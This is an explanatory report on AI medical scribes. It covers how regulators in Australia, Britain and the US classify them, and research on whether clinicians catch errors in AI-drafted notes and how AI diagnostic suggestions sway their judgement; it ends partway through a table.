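Under the Therapeutic Goods Administration's guidance, whether a scribe is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A scribe that records, transcribes and summarises is not a medical device as long as it adds no clinical content that the health professional did not explicitly state. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or tests, or determines which patients are most urgent, is likely to be one. A single product can have both kinds of function.

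The guidance goes through seven functions. The examples here apply them to the man with chest tightness.

| Function | Not a device | A device |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the patient's history | Shows his complete record in date order | Picks out entries that support a diagnosis of heart disease and suggests it |
| Drafting a referral letter | Repeats what the GP said or wrote | Adds a diagnosis or treatment she did not mention |
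| Summarising the record | Condenses it without judging what matters clinically | Ranks or interprets entries to suggest a diagnosis |
| Coding | Codes "chest tightness" because the GP said it | Works out from the talk of stairs that he has angina |
| Reference information | Opens a guideline on chest pain | Applies the guideline to him and recommends a drug |
| Chatbot | Finds his last ECG when the GP asks for it | Tells her that he probably has angina |
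| Insights | Organises what is already known | Lists diagnoses, tests or follow-up that she did not identify |

The line is clear enough for the chatbot and the insights feature but much less clear for summaries, because software probably can't write a useful summary without judging what matters. Keeping the detail about the stairs and leaving out a remark about parking already requires that judgement. The TGA deals with most of this problem by treating the selection of information as a device function only when it leads to a diagnostic or treatment suggestion. Coiera is stricter and would regulate any scribe that writes a summary.

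One of the TGA's worked examples is stricter about old records. In it, a scribe that drafts discharge summaries and letters is not a medical device, provided it "does not determine what is relevant" from the patient's electronic record. On a literal reading, a scribe that searched ten years of entries for those worth mentioning to a cardiologist would fail that condition, even if it suggested nothing.

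Two other worked examples describe scribes with identical functions. Each summarises a consultation and lets the clinician edit the summary before saving it. The TGA counts one of them as a device only because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patients' outcomes. The other is not counted as a device, since its maker presents it as help with paperwork.

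Regulating only one of two identical scribes can make sense if only that one is marketed as guiding diagnosis or improving patients' health. A doctor who buys a scribe because its maker says it guides diagnosis will probably rely on it for that, and it's reasonable to require a company that claims to improve patients' health to show that it does. But a company can't avoid regulation by describing a diagnostic feature modestly.

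### Why a disclaimer does not change the answer

The TGA gives the example of a scribe whose label and advertising describe it as an administrative tool, with a disclaimer that it offers nothing beyond what came up in the consultation. But users can request insights, including diagnoses and treatment options, and the company's sales material discusses this feature. The TGA treats the product as a medical device because the feature has a medical purpose. An on-screen warning that the insights do not replace a professional's decisions does not change that classification.

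Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) takes the same view. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk. Manufacturers should first try to design the risk out, then add other protections, and use warnings last. In the angina example, a scribe that left the assessment blank would be safer by design, while a line at the foot of the screen telling doctors not to rely on the software for diagnosis would still leave "Stable angina" in the assessment.

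Suggestions that the manufacturer did not intend are harder to regulate. The MHRA acknowledges that products built on language models sometimes go beyond their stated purpose, with or without a prompt from the user. It expects manufacturers to design against this, but it does not consider that a hallucination or misuse by a user gives a product a new purpose on its own. A summariser can therefore remain outside the device rules even if it hallucinates a diagnosis, or if a GP asks it for a list of possible causes and its manufacturer never offered it for that use.

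The TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and marketing. This makes it harder for a maker to call suggestions accidental if they appear regularly and doctors have come to expect them.

An update can also change a product's regulatory status. Under the Australian guidance, a developer that adds a diagnostic feature must withdraw the product until it has approval, remove the feature, or show that the product qualifies for an exemption. The TGA advises clinicians to check regularly whether an update has changed what their scribe is for.

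### Do options count as decisions?

Some people in the software industry object that a scribe that makes suggestions still leaves the decision to the doctor. Jessica White, of the Australian practice software company Best Practice, told The Medical Republic that a scribe recommending a course of treatment "is not actually deciding an outcome for you; it's presenting you with options". White supported approval before sale but thought the current process was complex and its scope ambiguous. She also worried about start-ups founded by doctors who don't have $100,000 to spend meeting the requirements.

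Not everyone in the industry sees regulation as such a burden. Emma Hossack, the chief executive of the Medical Software Industry Association, described an entry on the Australian register as "not especially onerous" and thought regulation was appropriate for scribes that could influence clinical decisions.

White's argument has some force, since a textbook also presents options and nobody regulates it as a medical device. The MHRA accepts a version of it, under which software that only provides reference information may fall outside the device rules because the clinician relies on her own knowledge. But a scribe that suggests diagnoses applies information to a particular patient, which a textbook does not do.

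The regulators' main answer is that a product can be a medical device without making decisions. The TGA's guidance covers software that "identifies, recommends or suggests" a diagnosis, and in its review the TGA expressed concern about outputs that may influence a decision. This seems right for text already in the draft. A diagnosis under "Assessment" goes into the record unless the doctor removes it, so it has more influence than one item on a list, even apart from how suggestions affect a doctor's judgement.

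Australian law does make a concession to products that only advise. A scribe can qualify for an exemption as clinical decision support if it meets these conditions:

- Its only purpose is to give a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It does not replace the professional's clinical judgement.
- It does not analyse information that came from another medical device.
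- It displays details of how it generated the recommendation.

An exempt scribe does not need an entry on the Australian register, but it is still a medical device. Its supplier must notify the TGA and be able to show that the scribe meets the basic requirements for safety and performance.

The last two conditions could exclude many scribes. An ECG machine is a medical device, so a scribe that used the man's ECG to revise its suggestion would not qualify. And a bare "Stable angina" in a note doesn't show how the scribe arrived at it. The TGA found this problem in scribes that make recommendations generally, according to Information Age. It said that users may not be able to tell how the software selected or prioritised information, which makes the result hard to assess. Harradine lists a systematic review of decision support software "notified as exempt" among the agency's next tasks, so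 companies that claim the exemption can expect the agency to check.

### Britain's rules and what patients report

The MHRA published its guidance, developed with NHS England, on July 29, 2026. Eight of its nine worked examples are almost the same as the TGA's, with the same answers. A scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself, but not if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or matches codes to words the clinician used.

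This position was more lenient than some people expected. In 2025, Hossack described the NHS as stricter than Australia and did not expect the TGA to follow the NHS in defining scribes as medical devices. Stanciuc wrote after the new guidance that the MHRA had not classified AI scribes as devices, but that is true only of scribes without a medical purpose.

In the ninth example, which has no Australian counterpart, a product drafts a report from a clinician's dictation and the patient's test results, then adds suggested diagnoses with little or no reasoning. The MHRA treats it as a device and points out that the clinician is meant to rely on the output instead of her own knowledge. But showing the reasoning would not necessarily exempt a product from the rules, because the insights button example includes no exception for products that do so.

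In Britain, a scribe that counts as a device needs a certificate from an outside body unless it falls into class I, the lowest risk class. Software goes into class IIa, the next class up, if it allows "direct diagnosis". That includes software that provides a diagnosis by itself, supplies decisive information for one, or is claimed to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. A scribe that estimated the man's probability of having angina to help his GP choose treatment could need outside certification. In Australia, a similar product might qualify for the exemption and need no entry on the register.

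In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology industry body techUK welcomed the clarity, but many doctors did not. The Royal College of Physicians objected that regulators could treat similar technologies differently based on how companies market them rather than how they work in practice. The rules do allow this, as the pair of identical scribes shows. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates that the policy relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

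As a result, hospitals and practices have to do some of the regulator's work. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, tells NHS organisations to check that a scribe has device certification if its functions require it. They should also have a process for spotting changes that might alter its regulatory status, and contracts that let them manage such changes, including updates to the AI model. Officials expect scribes to move on to ordering medicines and tests, so organisations may need to repeat these checks often.

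Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes an April 2026 YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, who were generally more comfortable with scribes doing administrative work than with anything that seemed to involve clinical judgement. Even so, only 45% were comfortable with scribes recording, transcribing and summarising, and 37% with them creating letters. Comfort also depended on the subject, falling from 48% for a routine health check to 23% for a conversation about domestic abuse. For the NHS rollout, 38% were in favour and 37% against, but strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%.

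Healthwatch also collected 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. These can't show how common errors are, but several patients noticed mistakes that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but described it as a typo.

A scribe with no diagnostic feature can still put a false diagnosis in the record, as other cases that Stanciuc reports from Healthwatch's warning show. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning there was no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was left with a diagnosis of demyelination. Another scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Both are failures of the transcribing and summarising that the MHRA leaves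 outside the device rules, because its guidance separates products by their purpose.

### The American test of independent review

US law goes further than Australia's exemption, because decision support software that meets certain conditions is not a medical device under US law. Congress set those conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them. The software must work with medical information, not images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

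Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, independent review requires giving the clinician a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing, along with the patient information it used and anything important that was missing. In the 2022 version, the agency cited automation bias as a reason for caution about software that gives a single answer or advises on urgent decisions. It relaxed its position on single answers in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

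If "stable angina" appeared in a draft without explanation, it would fail the independent review condition because the GP could not see what the suggestion was based on. A separate panel would be more likely to meet the condition if it listed angina among other possible causes, quoted what the patient said about the stairs and the landing, cited a guideline and showed that there was no ECG result yet. That panel would be a medical device in Britain. In Australia it would be a device but might not need to be registered, and in the US it might not be a device.

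Language models make it hard to say when a clinician has really reviewed the basis of a recommendation, because a model can write a convincing explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. The GP could check the panel's quotations against the transcript and decide whether they supported angina, which may be enough for her to form her own opinion. But she could not tell whether the quotations had influenced the model's answer, and she would have to notice for herself if the model had overlooked the father's heart attack.

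## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review AI drafts?

In the two experiments that come closest to answering this question, clinicians reviewing AI-written text missed between half and three-quarters of the errors. Neither tested the ordinary case, in which a doctor signs a scribe's note of a visit she conducted herself, and no study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured that. Researchers would need the draft, the signed note and a recording of the visit to check which of the draft's errors remained after sign-off. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, called in August for this kind of research and for studies that follow errors into the referrals, orders and AI summaries that reuse a signed note.

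### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

The first experiment used replies to patients' messages instead of notes. Many health systems let patients message their doctor through a website called a patient portal, and AI software can draft the reply. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes.

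Biro and colleagues, who also tested two commercial scribes with scripted visits, published the simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, and edited the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

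- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. It can kill a child within days, and it is easy to mistake for a stomach infection because it causes vomiting and stomach pain.

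Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so for each error, at least four physicians edited the reply but left the mistake in.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 physicians who considered them safe had just sent a patient a reply containing an error.

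With only 20 participants, the miss rates are imprecise. Thirteen misses out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. The simulation also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some participants might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without an AI draft, so the simulation can't show how many of the errors were due to the drafts. It does show that physician review does not reliably correct errors in a draft.

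Reviewing a reply also differs from reviewing a note. The physicians in the simulation could reread the patient's whole message, whereas a doctor checking a note usually compares it with her memory of a conversation. But she has also met the patient and formed her own opinion, which should help her notice a wrong diagnosis. It is unclear which difference matters more.

The second experiment measured how often reviewers notice omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed software that highlights likely errors in AI-written medical summaries, and tested it in 75 reviews by three clinicians from the research team. Without the software, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. They knew they were in a test of error detection, which probably made them more attentive than a doctor finishing her notes after a clinic. But they were reviewing benchmark documents, so they had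 no memory of a visit to draw on.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an omission. For the same project, two clinicians independently marked the omissions in a set of consultation summaries, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reviewers may therefore have noticed some of the omissions they "missed" but considered the missing details unimportant.

### Fewer edits and more errors at NYU Langone

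*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. The pilot covered the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that records what happened during the patient's stay for the next doctor.

The researchers selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting between four and eight days. Each admission had one summary written by the patient's clinicians and another written by an AI tool built into the hospital's record system. Ten residents (doctors in specialty training) edited the summaries to make them complete, concise, easy to follow and free of false statements. To imitate the time pressure on a ward, the researchers gave the residents ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit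 each summary. They did not tell the residents which summaries came from the AI.

Residents changed 31.5% of the AI text on average, compared with 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited summaries in pairs, also without knowing their origin. Two attendings judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. On false statements, the results were:

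| Attending physician's judgement | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| Edited physician summary had fewer false statements | 52 (26.0%) |
| Edited AI summary had fewer false statements | 19 (9.5%) |

When the attendings judged one summary more accurate, they chose the physician's almost three times as often as the AI's. In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician's summary, they rated it only slightly better. They considered the AI summaries more complete, and their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly between the two types of summary.

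Nobody counted the errors before the residents started editing, so the residents may have been worse at finding errors in the AI summaries, or those summaries may have had more errors to begin with. Either way, three minutes of editing did not make the AI summaries as accurate as the physicians' summaries, even though the residents apparently thought the AI summaries needed less work. Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors than they do now.

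The false statements may be less common with newer models. Attendings attributed many of them to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The tool used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that could not read a long record at once, so it had to summarise its own summaries, and this often confused the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround.

The residents in the pilot did not know which summaries a machine had written, although Small and colleagues acknowledge that the residents may have recognised the AI's style. Too much trust in machines, the usual explanation for poor review, may therefore not fully explain the results. The text itself may have been persuasive. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, William Small, the lead author, says that users need to know that AI can convince them a wrong draft is right.

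### Why an edit rate does not measure the quality of review

Hospitals can easily measure how much doctors edit AI drafts, and might use this to check whether doctors are reading them. Taylor and colleagues collected error reports and editing data at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024.

The physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of them, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details from the conversation that were inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft contained an incorrect instruction for a patient to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Another contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan.

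The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

Physicians may have carefully read the 14.9% of notes they signed unedited and found nothing to change, so this figure doesn't measure how many notes went unread. Physicians reported no problem in 68% of the drafts they assessed. If they had edited only to correct errors, about two-thirds of notes would have gone unedited. The comparison is rough because the two samples contained different notes, but it suggests that many edits had nothing to do with errors.

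Taylor and colleagues also did not link the error reports to the edits, so their data can't show how many of the reported errors were still in the notes after sign-off. Because the error reports came from the physicians who used the scribe, an error that a physician overlooked would appear in neither the reports nor the edits.

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about why they edit AI drafts. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, but 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read, and 25 mentioned satisfying billing or legal requirements. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the patient turned out to have the disease.

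Clinicians do correct some serious mistakes in AI drafts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the same institution. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% included a change to a test, procedure or order, and 27.3% a change to a medicine. In one draft, the scribe recorded a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump", which the clinician changed to 500 mg.

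But many changes to clinical content add to a draft that was already correct. Replacing "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy" makes a note more useful to a neurologist without correcting an error. Guo and colleagues also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they compared the drafts with the final versions, not with the conversations. Their method could not detect a wrong dose that appeared in both versions.

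The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. The vendor in Taylor and colleagues' study divided the number of changed words by the length of the finished note. If the GP in the chest-tightness example changed "Stable angina" to "Possible stable angina", she would correct the most serious problem in her 27-word draft with an edit of less than 4%. If she instead shortened "Symptoms are exertional and resolve with rest" to "Symptoms exertional, resolve with rest", the edit would measure 8% and leave the false diagnosis in place.

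Researchers disagree about what a high or low edit rate means. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations that treats heavy editing as a sign of poor drafts and extra work. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes doctors leave unedited, because a rise could mean doctors are becoming less vigilant. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the edit rate alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

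In one case from the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, and the AI's draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Counting edits would not distinguish this important change from any other rewritten sentence.

Surveys of clinicians can't measure missed errors either, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed. In Blease and colleagues' survey, 57% of the 141 British GPs who used scribes said they corrected errors often or almost always, and 14% said the errors had significant to critical implications. Doctors in the randomised trial of Nabla and DAX Copilot, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

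### Why errors get past the reader

Careful review can catch many errors in some kinds of text. In one study of notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *For the record*, their review of the research on scribes.

Speech recognition errors are often easy to spot because they make no sense. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a report from a cardiology clinic, describes a newer AI scribe that once transcribed pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Another of the scribe's drafts advised a heart patient to "continue chemotherapy" after the patient had talked about past cancer treatment. A cardiologist would immediately suspect a mistake in either line.

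But "stable angina" is a sensible diagnosis in well-formed medical English, and nothing about it would make the GP stop. The same was true of the reply about a stomach bug. A reader given a plausible explanation may not look for another. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says that fluent, confident language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

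Careful reading also takes time that clinicians may not have. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In Blease and colleagues' survey, 92 of 141 scribe users saw at least 26 patients a day. At that pace, a GP who used a scribe for 26 patients would spend almost two hours editing. Scribes appeal to doctors largely because they save time, and reviewing every draft thoroughly gives up part of that benefit.

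Doctors who postpone the review have to rely on an older memory of the visit. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians assessed the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the recording ended, and for a quarter of the drafts the delay was at least 21 hours. These delays apply to the research survey, and the physicians may have signed the notes earlier. But a doctor who leaves her notes until the evening waits a similar time and sees many other patients in between. If she no longer remembers which ear hurt, she will probably accept whichever one the draft mentions.

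Good drafts can make this worse by giving the doctor less reason to check. In its 2025 review of medical software, the TGA recorded that some users of AI products became complacent over time, for example by checking the output less rigorously after a brief trial period. This finding applied to AI products in health care generally, not only scribes, and the TGA did not measure how common the complacency was. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance also fell during their single-session simulation, in which 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error.

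Better scribes may not make review less important. Suppose an improved product makes an error in one note out of 20 instead of one in three. The doctor will sign fewer faulty notes overall, but she may be less likely to notice a faulty one after reading so many correct ones in a row.

Even an attentive reader can miss an omission such as the father's heart attack, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. In an example from Sorin and Klang, the note omits a patient's breathlessness, and the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it.

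### What this could mean for a day's notes

Suppose a doctor reviews 20 AI drafts in a day and 31.3% of them contain an error, the rate that Fox and colleagues found. About six drafts would be faulty. If she missed errors as often as the physicians in the patient-message simulation did, 65% to 75% of the time, she would sign four or five faulty notes that day. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different tasks.

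The result depends heavily on the assumed miss rate. In the table, the other figures stay the same and each faulty draft counts as having one error.

| Where the miss rate comes from | Share missed | Faulty notes signed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-message simulation | 65–75% | 4.1–4.7 |
| Omissions in Bedi and colleagues' unaided reviews | 50% | 3.1 |
| Speech recognition notes cited by O´Kane and colleagues | 12% | 0.8 |

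The lowest estimate is probably too low for AI scribes, because their errors tend to look more plausible than those of speech recognition software. The highest may be too high, since a doctor who was in the room knows things the physicians in the simulation did not. But Fox and colleagues' error rate is a low estimate, and correcting it would raise all three results. A doctor also has more than one chance to miss something when a draft contains several errors.

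Many of these errors would do little damage. The number of serious ones is better estimated from the 5.3% of drafts in which physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study found an error that could cause serious harm. A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day would get about one of these a day. At the miss rates from the simulation, the doctor would sign three or four of them in a five-day week without correcting the error.

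## How do AI diagnostic suggestions affect a clinician's judgement?

Clinicians become more accurate when an AI suggestion is correct and less accurate when it is wrong. Recent experiments that measured both effects found a net gain, because the advice was right more often than wrong. However, the clinicians in these experiments knew the advice came from a machine. A GP who finds "Stable angina" in an AI-drafted note may mistake the AI's suggestion for a summary of what she said.

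### Why people rely too much on automated advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), they attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention, and concluded that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to think about. Skipping checks is a reasonable way to save effort if the system is usually right, so the habit is hard to give up.

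Goddard and colleagues documented the same bias in a 2012 systematic review focused on clinical decision support. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists the main conditions that make it more likely: a high workload, a complex task, time pressure, and trust in the system. A GP who is running late and whose software has been right all week meets most of these conditions. Various measures reduce the bias, but none removes it reliably.

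Most of the recent experiments measure only how often clinicians accept wrong advice, not how often they overlook a diagnosis that the software did not list. Acceptance is easier to test because researchers can show clinicians a wrong answer and count how many adopt it.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate of automation bias comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3%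 to 45.5%.

Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions raised the radiologists' scores, so the gap overstates the harm done by incorrect ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

Explanations may not help clinicians spot bad AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in a 2023 *JAMA* study that used written cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians in that study less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. They also describe a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

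Training is another possible protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

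| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

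Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but their design can't fully separate that bias from the effect of not having correct advice. The comparison group had correct advice for all six cases, and no group worked without AI. Some physicians who gave a wrong diagnosis after reading wrong advice might have given the same diagnosis alone. The trial does show that a 20-hour course was not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

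Clinicians may also be unable to tell when AI has misled them. In a small teaching exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students did not seem able to tell reliably whether a chatbot's influence was helpful or harmful.

### What clinicians gain from good advice

Even modest help with diagnosis could prevent a lot of harm. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the US.

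*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial comparing physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on the cases by itself. In a second trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer.

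More recent results are better. According to Bokov and colleagues, meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians assisted by language models did better on average than unassisted clinicians on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely between studies, and publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often, may have inflated the average. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found a benefit whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

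*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a Spanish experiment, the closest to a scribe with a suggestion feature. Thirteen family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons for them, and questions the doctor could ask. In the other 120, the doctors had no help.

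Doctors submitted up to three diagnoses after each consultation. After statistical adjustment, the list included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% of those without it. The doctor's first choice was correct more often with the assistant (57.0% versus 47.8%), but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (11%) longer.

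The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. It raised accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest. Doctors who did poorly alone also gained more than those who did well. These patterns may be exaggerated, because the researchers classified cases and doctors by their results in the unassisted consultations. If a case looked hard partly through bad luck, accuracy on it would seem to improve with the assistant even if the assistant had no effect.

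*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models significantly improved how well less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists significantly. The gain was much smaller when the lists were biased.

The choice of comparison affects how large the benefit looks. The Spanish doctors could not look anything up in either condition, which no GP would accept in practice, and the study team included the company that makes the assistant. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included a fairer comparison. In this study, 250 physicians wrote treatment plans without help, with a tool that retrieved reference material, or with an AI system that used the same material to build a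 plan. The plans averaged 53.4, 61.1 and 66.3 points out of 100, respectively. The AI system improved plans by 12.9 points over no help, but by only 5.2 points over the retrieval tool. These scores measure how many of an expert panel's requirements each plan met, so they don't show whether patients would have done better.

### Benefit and harm in the same decisions

Comparing only average accuracy can hide the errors that advice introduces. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured these errors separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered each question alone. An AI system called CORA then showed its own answer with passages from medical guidelines or a textbook, and the physicians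 rated whether each passage supported that answer. They could then keep or change their original choice.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of them, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Readers can also use the published counts to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician correct before | Physician correct after | Change |
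|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) | +16.1 points |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) | −18.5 points |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) | +11.8 points |

Even before they saw CORA's answers, the physicians did worse on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. This is a problem for human oversight, because reviewers are most useful when they can correct the AI's errors. On the questions CORA got wrong, only about half of the physicians' initial answers were right, and they abandoned 17 of those 48 right answers after seeing CORA's.

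The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. CORA was right in 171 cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, and the physician adopted its answer in 110 of them. In the other 61, the physician's final answer was still wrong. In this experiment, physicians therefore lost more correct answers by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much. A physician who always adopted CORA's answer would have scored 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% that the physicians achieved by using their judgement.

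Citations strongly affected whether physicians changed their minds. When CORA was wrong and none of the passages it cited seemed to support its answer, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one passage seemed supportive, they kept it in 8 of 23. Physicians often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease but didn't show that the answer was correct.

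The estimate of harm from supported wrong answers is imprecise because it rests on those 23 decisions. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Passages may have looked most convincing on questions where the physician was already unsure, in which case some of the doubt attributed to the citations was there beforehand. And because the physicians always answered alone first, some of the overall improvement may have come from considering the question twice.

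### How often does advice have to be right?

Assistance improves accuracy overall if the gains from right advice outweigh the losses from wrong advice. Suppose right advice adds *g* percentage points to a clinician's accuracy, wrong advice removes *l* points, and a proportion *p* of the advice is right. The average change is:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is zero when *p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*). If right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice removes 15, assistance helps only when more than 15/25, or 60%, of the advice is right.

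Two of the experiments provide enough data to replace these invented figures. The calculation for the Spanish simulation uses the doctor's first diagnosis and the unadjusted counts.

| | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 points | 15 points | 60% | – |
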